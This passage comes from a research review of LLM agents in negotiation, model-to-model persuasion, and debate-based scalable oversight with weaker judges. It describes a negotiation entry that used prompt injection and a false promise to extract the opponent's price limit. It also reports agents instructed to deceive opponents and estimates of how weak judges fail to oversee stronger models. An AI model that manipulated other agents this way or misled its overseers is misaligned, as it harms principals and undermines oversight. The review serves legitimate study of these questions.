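| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | no clear effect | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

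Warm agents earned more because they closed more deals. In completed deals, they earned no more than colder agents, and slightly less in three of the four exercises. The value the two sides created together followed the same pattern. In the rental negotiations, 50 more points of warmth was associated with about 520 more joint points, on an average of 3,807, but there was no clear difference among completed deals.

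Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate, but dominant agents took more of the surplus in completed chair sales. Extreme dominance without warmth could still backfire. MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Its opponents often walked away, so it also struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0", which combined dominance with warmth, was instructed to build rapport above all and then use whatever it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well at closing deals, claiming value and creating it.

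Warmth may help less with better models. GPT-4o-mini failed to close 32% of the chair sales, although a worthwhile price always existed. The leading models in recent tests close nearly every feasible deal, so warmth can add few more, and instructions about price matter relatively more.

Entrants also chose their own style, so warm instructions may have been better in other ways, such as being more careful or more complete. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (2025) offers some support for a causal effect. In its simulated price bargaining, agreeableness and extraversion significantly affected how well negotiators achieved their goals. The entrants seem to have concluded from their first-round results that less warmth would work better. Among the 157 who entered both rounds, the second set of instructions was on average less warm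 and more dominant.

Two of the most successful entries changed what the agent did as well as how it spoke. Before bargaining, the overall winner, "NegoMate", had to write an analysis of its goals, the value of each term, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means sending text that the other model mistakes for an instruction. It asked its opponent to list a first, second and final offer, and falsely promised that it would not see the answer. In one chair sale, the buyer listed its limit of $120 as its final offer, so the seller accepted that price and took the entire surplus. Inject+Voss came second for value claimed, but its method may not work against a model that resists such requests.

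Instructions did not remove the model's own errors. In one sale, a buyer that could have bought the chair at the shop for $120 agreed to pay $126 for it and a small cushion. The buyer violated its limit unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to its principal.

### One car, many authors

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked how much of the difference between principals remains when they delegate. Participants wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and one for a seller of a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a $4,000 surplus to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and their bonus rose with the surplus their agents obtained. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste or attitude to risk should not have affected the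 results. Other participants negotiated over the same car directly with each other.

Outcomes between agents were at least as varied as those between people, even though the agents shared a model. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, summarizes the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. The summary reports that variance was 16.5% higher with agents (about 8% higher in standard deviation), and that about 35% of the deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% of those between agents. People seem to feel some pressure to split evenly, which may not affect an agent unless its principal mentions fairness.

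According to eLLMo, who wrote each side's instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. Imas and colleagues found that the content of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent their meaning, accounted for 63%. The writers' measured characteristics, including personality and gender, accounted for only about 17%, though no agent had any information about its writer. Some patterns reversed when people delegated to agents. For example, women did worse than men when selling in person, but their selling agents did better than men's.

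*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own objective "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. The variation between authors is consistent with such a skill. But most of it is unrelated to any measured trait, and some may come from lucky wording that the same person would not repeat in another task. Testing the same authors on several unrelated negotiations would show how much of their advantage carries over from one to another.

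### Telling agents to bargain harder

Both experiments compared instructions that people had chosen to write. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead added particular instructions to agents and measured the change. In their game, which resembles the board game Risk, four players compete for territory on a map that each can only partly see. The first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can negotiate privately but don't have to keep their promises. The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, assigned at random.

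Negotiation affected who won. Agents won 22.2% of games under the normal rules, 16.7% when told to deal with a single partner, and 12.3% when they could not negotiate.

In 82 games against agents, people bargained harder than the agents did. They accepted an opponent's proposal without a counteroffer in 56.3% of their deals, compared with 67.6% for agents playing from the same positions. O'Neill and colleagues therefore told agents to propose deals that favoured themselves more, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling them to seek more troops from their opponents had the same effect. Allowing them to deceive opponents when necessary also raised the win rate.

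Over 162 starting positions, the agent won about 50 games when instructed to bargain harder, compared with 36 without that instruction. If the instruction had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would have about an 8% chance of occurring, according to a simple test. O'Neill and colleagues used the same positions in each condition, so a test that matches games by position could be more precise. Asking for troops produced a similar gain, which makes a real effect more likely.

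In the same game, using a stronger model raised the win rate more than telling agents to bargain harder did, although the comparison is rough. In the 82 positions that people had played, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, won 44.6% of games, while agents drawn from all six models won 22.0%. That is a difference of about 23 percentage points, compared with a gain of about 9 from the instruction to bargain harder. The 23-point difference doesn't measure negotiation alone, because skill on the board also contributes to winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted proposals without a counteroffer in 79.8% of its deals, more often than the average agent, so its advantage must have come from something other than refusing first offers.

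### Why some experiments find little effect

Instructions mattered little in the marketplace experiments Project Deal and Project Swap. This does not rule out that better instructions helped in the experiments above.

The range of instructions is one possible explanation. The MIT entrants' instructions ranged from a request to negotiate as badly as possible to a detailed procedure for preparation. Most people selling a used lamp would probably ask only for a good price and perhaps a friendly tone, and agents with similar requests should get similar results. Higher stakes would encourage more effort. Imas and colleagues paid participants according to their agents' results and let them revise their instructions, so participants had a reason and a chance to write better ones.

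A small experiment can also miss a real effect. Individual chair sales in the MIT competition varied much more than the agents' averages did, with a standard deviation of about $31. Suppose one set of instructions earns $4.59 more per sale than another, the typical difference between an average entrant and a good one. A conventional test would need about 700 sales with each set to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A marketplace experiment with a few hundred deals could easily miss it, even though it would be valuable to a firm that makes thousands of sales.

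An instruction may also change an agent's tone without changing its offers. Suppose a seller with a minimum of $50 normally opens at $100 and comes down by $10 at a time. If its principal tells it to be tough, it may send blunter messages with the same prices, and the buyer can still get the same final offer by waiting. An instruction to open at $130 and never go below $80 changes the prices. The dominance score in the MIT competition covered both kinds of instruction, since it counted a forceful manner as well as advice on opening offers and using outside alternatives. O'Neill and colleagues' instruction was about the terms of the deals agents proposed. Opening prices predicted the final deals in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, so an instruction that leaves the opening price unchanged may have little effect.

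### Crossing models with instructions

Neither of the two large experiments can show whether instructions matter more than the model, because all the agents in each experiment ran on the same model. The model therefore explains none of the differences between them, even if it matters in other settings. eLLMo concludes from the car experiment that the author of the prompt matters more than the model, but the 73% figure cannot support this because it only describes variation among those agents.

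Imas and colleagues also report that better models made little difference. This finding is more relevant, but what it means depends on who gets the better model. If both sides upgrade, neither gains an advantage, and the average split may stay the same. A principal with a weaker agent is in a different position, because only the opponent has upgraded.

Experiments that vary the model under fixed instructions have the opposite limitation. The models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament all received the same tactical advice, but their surplus shares differed widely, so giving every model good advice does not make them equal. The weaker models might have caught up if they alone had received it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes its own experiment and the two large ones as varying different layers of delegation: the provider, the prompt and the principal.

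An experiment would settle the question if each model negotiated under each set of instructions, in both roles, against the same opponents. The invented results below show what a principal could learn from an agent's average gain on a $40 surplus.

| Agent | Plain instructions | Expert instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | $12 | $17 |
| Stronger model | $18 | $21 |

Here, switching to the stronger model adds $6 with plain instructions, and switching to expert instructions adds $5 with the weaker model. A principal who cannot afford the stronger model could therefore recover most of the difference by writing better instructions. But this might not last, because anyone can copy good instructions, and a principal who used them with the stronger model would again be ahead, by $4. If instead the weaker model could not follow expert instructions, it might stay at $12 while the stronger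 one rose to $21, and better instructions would widen the gap.

*Cooperate to Compete* comes closest to this design because it tested the same instructions on several models, but an average across six models does not show whether the weaker ones gained more or less than the stronger ones. A full experiment would also need instructions from many authors, so that the result does not depend on one prompt. Recording each agent's opening offer and concessions would show whether the instructions changed its bargaining or only its tone.

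## Persuasion experiments between models

An agent can win a better price by opening high and waiting, without changing what the other side believes. It can also try to change those beliefs, for example by arguing that a used car is reliable. AI systems are now better at persuading people than expert human persuaders are, but what persuades a person may not persuade another agent, so researchers have also had models try to persuade one another.

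### Measuring a change of belief

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, used a design that most of these experiments share. The target first states how strongly it agrees with a claim, from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own view. The target gives a final score after one argument, or after up to four with replies in between. Each target started from the same recorded statement with every persuader, which made the persuaders easier to compare.

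The researchers divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, because it has covered two of the three points available. One that drops from 2 to 1 scores −1, because it can't drop any further. A one-point drop from 2 therefore cancels out three one-point rises from 2.

A change in a model's answer means little if its first answer is unstable. When Bozdag and colleagues repeated the opening question, the score they had recorded for Llama-3.1-8B matched its most frequent answer in only 16% of cases, compared with 75% for Llama-3.3-70B. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) included a control condition without any persuasion tactic, and Llama-3.1-8B still changed its stance and kept the new one in 87% of trials. The figure was lower with each of five tactics, between 66% and 81%. Some of what looks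 like persuasion in a small model may therefore be instability, and a control group is needed to measure how much.

### Persuaders and targets in a grid

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a persuader's strength as the fraction of false facts that the target accepts, and the target's resistance as one minus that fraction. Both scores come from the same result, so a single pairing cannot show whether the persuader was strong or the target weak. Researchers separate the two by pairing every persuader with every target. They average the fraction accepted across all targets to measure a persuader's strength, and across all persuaders to measure a target's susceptibility.

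In Bozdag and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. Llama-3.3-70B was the most persuasive on both matters of opinion and false claims. Susceptibility to persuasion was less consistent. GPT-4o was among the hardest models to persuade with one argument about a matter of opinion, but over four arguments it shifted more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Bozdag and colleagues therefore treat susceptibility as a separate property that existing safety evaluations do not capture.

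Cheng and You gave every persuader the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, to isolate the persuader's effect. The table shows how far the target moved on average, on a seven-point scale, over 475 claims, most of them from debate sites and similar collections.

| Persuader | One argument | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
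| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A study with only one argument would have missed most of DeepSeek-R1's lead over Llama-3.1-8B, which grew from 0.19 points after one argument to 0.85 after three rounds. The larger models varied their messages more as the conversation went on, which Cheng and You interpret as a sign that these models were adapting what they disclosed.

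Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness rises with size, but the two Llama models are an exception. The 70-billion-parameter model moved the target only 0.02 points further over three rounds than the 8-billion-parameter one. Training can also make up for size. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model moved the target by 0.21 points over three rounds before the researchers trained it to persuade and by 0.38 afterwards, close to the 70-billion model's 0.44. It also moved two other targets further than before, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of the one it trained against.

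### The size of the target

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, tested nine small and mid-sized open models in a grid, with each model serving as both convincer and skeptic. The models played invented people, such as a German metalworker or a Ghanaian fisherman, and argued over propaganda statements. Before and after each argument, Roy put the statement to the skeptic in five wordings and recorded the probability it gave to each permitted answer. Some wordings asked whether the statement was true and others whether it was false, which helps expose a model that agrees with everything. Roy then compared the earlier and later answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with 0 meaning no change.

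Changing the target had a much larger effect than changing the persuader. The best persuader, Mistral-Nemo, averaged about 0.15, 26% above the weakest. As targets, the models ranged from about 0.04 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to about 0.25 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

The comparison among Alibaba's four Qwen1.5 models, which have 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, comes closest to isolating the effect of size. When other Qwen models argued with them, the 7-billion model moved the most and the 14-billion model hardly moved. Across all nine persuaders, the 1.8-billion model was the hardest of the four to move, followed by the 14-, 4- and 7-billion models. Larger persuaders did little better than smaller ones and sometimes did slightly worse.

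Roy suggests that a mid-sized model understands an argument well enough to respond to it but lacks the stable views needed to resist it. On this account, the smallest model may not follow the argument. In another of Roy's experiments, the 1.8-billion-parameter model flagged almost none of the texts as biased, although other judges flagged many. This suggests that it responds weakly to what it reads. Roy's score records the size of a change but not its direction, so a target that moves away from the persuader's position still counts as persuaded.

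Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that their smallest target model was the easiest to persuade. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, so only the target varied. Six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions and then faced up to four arguments for the wrong answer. After each argument, the models had to answer a separate prompt with only yes or no, so that a polite reply would not be counted as a change of belief. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the arguments did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

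| Target | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

When Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer, it did so after the first argument 82.5% of the time. The larger Llama model resisted persuasion better, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the 72-billion-parameter one by almost 17 points on average. Most of that difference comes from the hate-speech questions, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The larger Qwen model scored slightly higher on general facts. The measure can also overstate the resistance of a model that knows less, since a question it got wrong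 from the start counts as one on which it wasn't misled.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. The reasoning result fits Roy's grid, where the most resistant target was trained on a reasoning model's output. The exceptions to the size trend are large enough that parameter count is a poor guide to any one model's resistance. Nearly all these targets are at least a generation old, and Huang and colleagues note that they tested no frontier-scale models.

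Huang and colleagues also asked the targets to report their confidence, from 0 to 5, with each answer. Stating an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it in people, but reporting confidence lowered the models' resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 61.1% to 4.9% on hate speech under the standard arguments. But two of the weakest targets mostly improved, including Mistral-7B, which gained 36.3 points on general facts under the standard arguments.

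### Equal gaps, unequal results

Using a single capability gap for persuasion assumes that a more capable model is more persuasive and, to a matching degree, harder to persuade, much as a single Elo rating covers both attack and defence in chess. If susceptibility rises and then falls with model size, the gap no longer determines the result.

In one pair from Roy's Qwen comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model tries to persuade the 7-billion model, and in another the 4-billion model tries to persuade the 1.8-billion model. Both persuaders have roughly twice as many parameters as their targets. But the 7-billion model is the most easily persuaded in the family, while the 1.8-billion model scored only about 0.03 to 0.05 against any persuader.

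Scores also vary when there is no capability gap. When each model argued with a copy of itself, Qwen1.5-7B scored 0.14, Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.01, and Phi-3-mini scored 0.25. The weaker agent can also have more influence than the stronger one. Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, moved the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 0.04, but typically moved by 0.23 to 0.26 itself, whichever model was arguing. The size gap would have predicted the opposite result, although the small model can't be called the winner because it may not have understood the arguments.

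Cheng and You's results support the same point with targets of almost equal size. The table shows how far each target moved on the seven-point scale when the persuader was the 3-billion-parameter Llama model before its persuasion training, and when it was DeepSeek-R1.

| Target | 3B persuader, one argument | DeepSeek-R1, one argument | 3B persuader, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
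| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

One argument from the 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B about five times as far as one from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B, the opposite of what a principal would expect from the capability gap alone.

Giving each model separate scores for strength and susceptibility would help, but the two scores would not fully predict the results, which also depend on the particular pair of models and the length of the conversation. Over three rounds, replacing the 3-billion-parameter persuader with DeepSeek-R1 added 1.06 points against Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.26 against Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B was the hardest of the three to move with a single argument from DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen2.5-7B was the hardest over three rounds.

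### When changing one's mind is right

The main objection to treating susceptibility as a weakness is that an agent should change its mind when it hears a good argument, so even a perfectly rational target would often be persuaded. For example, a buyer's agent that refuses to believe a genuine inspection report serves its principal badly.

Resisting persuasion is different from being correct. Suppose a target answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a persuader then argues for a wrong answer to each of those 80 and for the right answer to each of the other 20.

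| Target | Answers unchanged | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100 | 80 |
| Always gives way | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts 90% of the corrections and 10% of the false arguments | 74 | 90 |

A resistance score would rank the first target highest, although the third is right more often. To tell them apart, an experiment needs some persuaders that argue for true claims and some that argue for false ones.

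**Falsehoods.** Huang and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong answers, so their results show which targets persuaders can mislead but not which can learn. Bozdag and colleagues used 817 false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The two GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next best target. In many conversations about false claims, the target's agreement rose during the conversation but fell when the researchers asked for its final view of the original claim. Bozdag and colleagues think this happened because strong targets had persuaded weaker persuaders to change position. The targets would then have reported agreement with the persuader's new position, and rejected the original claim when the final question repeated it.

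A model that resists persuasion better than others can still be easy to mislead. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested both misleading and corrective arguments over several turns. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-4o was right only 27.32% of the time under sustained misleading persuasion. The difference in subject matter may explain part of the contrast with Bozdag and colleagues' results, since training data probably contains many corrections of common misconceptions but far fewer discussions of a specialist exam question.

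A target model that accepts a correction may be weighing the argument or merely deferring to whoever contradicts it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers evidence of both. The rebuttals that changed models' answers contained better reasoning on average, which suggests that the quality of the argument matters. But casual, confident contradiction had a persuasion rate of 84.5% and led models to abandon both right and wrong answers. A high rate of accepted corrections is therefore reassuring only if the target also rejects false corrections.

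On matters of opinion, such as whether shops should sell lab-grown meat, there is no correct answer against which to judge a change of mind. Bozdag and colleagues used 961 claims of this kind, and the GPT models were more flexible on them than on false claims. That flexibility is reasonable if the agent's principal has no view on the matter. But if the principal prefers, for example, a quiet hotel to a central one, an agent that adopts the seller's opinion has failed its principal even though it has accepted no falsehood. Cheng and You's results also concern stances on debatable claims, so they show which models have influence but not which targets made mistakes.

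### From stated belief to action

An agent faces no consequences for saying it agrees, and a model may do so to be polite. Bozdag and colleagues therefore asked multiple-choice questions after some conversations. When the options described degrees of support for the claim, the target's choice matched its reported opinion more than 90% of the time in most settings. In the test on false claims, the options included the right answer and the false one the persuader promoted. Depending on the model, the target both reported support for the false answer and chose it in 64% to 78% of cases. These shifts were more than polite wording, but a wrong choice still had no consequences for anyone.

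Jeong and colleagues examined how agents behave after persuasion. Their agents first discussed a controversial claim and then did an unrelated job, either writing code or researching a topic on the web. Agents that had heard persuasive arguments spent 96 seconds on web research, 56% longer than the 61 seconds spent by agents that had a neutral conversation. However, agents with no prior conversation took 83 seconds, which weakens the evidence that persuasion caused the difference. Agents that had changed their stance also behaved much like those that had not, and agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably show larger changes in behaviour.

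This result is a reason not to predict an agent's actions from its susceptibility score. But the jobs were unrelated to the claims, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a belief bears directly on the decision, such as when a buyer's agent comes to believe that a car is worth more.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used current models and came closer to testing a decision with consequences. Two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. It negotiated fairly in the baseline, and in the persuasion condition it had instructions to persuade the other agent to accept its preferred time. Each of 18 pairs negotiated 100 times per condition.

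Persuasion raised the share of negotiations that ended in the preferred time from 2.7% to 36.3%, but with persuasion, 34.9% ended with no meeting. On average, the influencing agent gained almost nothing. The two effects can cancel out. If every other negotiation ended in an acceptable time and fair negotiation never failed, the average score would be 0.363 + 0.288 × 0.5 = 0.51 with persuasion and 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5 = 0.51 without it.

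The outcome depended heavily on the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often offered a compromise, which the persuader rejected, and persuasion lowered the persuader's score in five of the six pairs with this target. Against Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini, persuasion raised the score in seven of twelve pairs. Persuasion also worked in the study's other tests, where one agent had to approve another's request, but no clear ranking of persuaders emerged.

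These figures measure only agreements, so they do not show whether a target that accepted the persuader's time had changed its mind or simply given in. Sonnet 4.6's offers of compromise made persuasion less rewarding, but its user was still left without a meeting whenever the persuader held out.

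## Debates and deception games between unequal models

Most of the persuaders described so far had no opponent. When another agent argues back, three capability gaps can matter. One advocate may be more capable than its opponent. Two equally capable debaters may both be more capable than the judge who chooses between them. Or weak and strong models may discuss a question as peers, without a judge.

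### Two strong debaters before a weaker judge

Researchers have mostly studied debates in which the judge is weaker than the debaters, because people might one day use debate to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this use in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers. The judge saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a lone adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

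| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap. With a lone adviser, the model judge did little better than chance. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an adviser defends right and wrong answers equally often, and convinces the judge of 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 95% of the time when the adviser is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, or 57.5% overall. If a more persuasive adviser raises the two success rates to 98% and 90%, the judge's accuracy falls to 54%.

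When a more persuasive model argues both sides of a debate, much of its extra skill cancels out, but judges benefit if that skill helps the correct side more. In a tournament of 20 debaters, Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their overall skill. Judges therefore became more accurate with stronger debaters, even though stronger models made them less accurate when advising alone.

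The verified quotes were essential because, without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story and the judge could not have known. The debaters' advantage was mainly information, since the judges lacked the text but were otherwise about as capable.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added a gap in ability between debaters and judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges as weak as Gemma 7B on nine tasks. In the three reading tasks, the judge could not see the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On all nine tasks, judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only in the reading tasks, with little or no benefit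 elsewhere. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly.

Kenton and colleagues note that an adviser that must defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline, so they also let the adviser choose its answer. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether it chose correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge accepted slightly fewer correct answers but rejected many more wrong ones.

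### What newer models show

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, focused on the harder case, in which the judge can see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The gain in the table is in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

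| Debater and judge | Debater's own solve rate | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
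| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The size of the capability gap does not explain which judges benefited. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solve rates (8.5 and 8.7 points), but only the larger Qwen pair's judge improved. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap, and its judge did not improve.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the three successful pairs, judges checked claims themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% when it heard only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic, where it tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it. Both conditions held in the three successful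 pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

When the critic helped, its first message provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the programming tests, using a second adviser instead of a critic did not close the gap. Judges seem to have needed an independent check more than additional argument.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to opposite sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not improve their accuracy, which was 51.3% before the advice and 48.8% after. The results for model judges were mixed.

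| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The results for people differed partly because about half the human judges began with a mistaken view of the topic, which left more errors for debate to correct, while most of the models started with the correct answers.

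Gemma answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly on its own, but its accuracy fell to about chance after it read two skilled arguments. An opposing argument cannot protect a judge too weak to tell which argument is better, and it may even lead the judge to give up correct answers.

### From general ability to skill at a game

These studies tested a handful of pairs, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how skill at a contest changes across models with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377. The contests included a debate before a judge and Mafia, a game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. The enemy eliminates a villager each night, and by day all surviving players talk and vote to expel a suspect.

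The researchers computed two Elo ratings per model in each game, one for each role. In Mafia these were for playing a villager and playing the enemy. In the debates they were for judging and debating, and the debaters' side won when the judge chose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues then related these game ratings to the general rating with a line that is flat at both ends:

Game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general rating − lower threshold)

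The formula applies only when a model's general ability is between a lower and an upper threshold. Below the lower threshold, the model cannot play the game, so a small improvement in general ability makes no difference. Above the upper threshold, the model already plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is far more intelligent.

Between the thresholds, the slope determines how much of a lead in general rating carries over to the game. In a game with identical roles and a slope of 1, a 100-point lead in general rating gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%. With a slope of 0.5, the lead in the game shrinks to 50 points and the expected score to 57%. If both players are above the upper threshold, the lead has no effect and the expected score is 50%.

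In Mafia, models became better at both deceiving as mafia and detecting deception as villagers. Both skills improved roughly linearly with general ability, but detection improved faster. In debates about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat, as one would expect if a better debater strengthens the false side and the true side equally. Each set of debates used only 20 questions, and in one set neither role improved much. Khan and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with verified quotes, where the true side gained more.

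Engels and colleagues also estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed a chain of oversight, in which the trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step must succeed. With the number of steps that gave the best odds, the estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The options included a single step, so overseeing the stronger model directly would do no better by the same estimates.

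The two percentages are not directly comparable because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas villagers who play at random almost never win. At a 400-point gap, the debate judge would therefore do only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing.

### A strong advocate against a weak one

In the debates described so far, the two debaters were equally capable, so their skills could cancel out. In a real dispute, one side may have the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured how much this matters in 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had disagreed in each case, so both sides had a respectable argument. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases.

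The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so every advocate would have won about half the time if judges had decided purely on the merits. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest and GPT-4o the weakest. The results show that the choice of advocate changed many decisions, but they cannot show that the judges decided wrongly, because these cases have no agreed answer.

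GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smallest judges, seemed the hardest to sway, but a further test suggests that it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. Swapping the order of the two sides changed its verdict in 58% of cases, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When given only an argument against its original decision, it changed that decision 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weak judge may therefore appear independent when given both sides but still be swayed by either side alone.

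An opponent can also help a more capable judge by reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, reversed its decision in 11% of cases when a new argument appeared on its own and in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to the model's earlier decision. The researchers attribute this difference to sycophancy. Two opposed advocates largely remove the pressure to agree because the judge cannot agree with both.

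A summary of the arguments from the real case slightly helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. GPT-4o with the summary beat GPT-4o without it in 56% to 68% of contests, depending on the judge, though only one of the four results was significant on its own. The judges' rankings only partly matched those of two law graduates, who also rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest but did not put GPT-4o last. The two graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

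### Weak and strong models as peers

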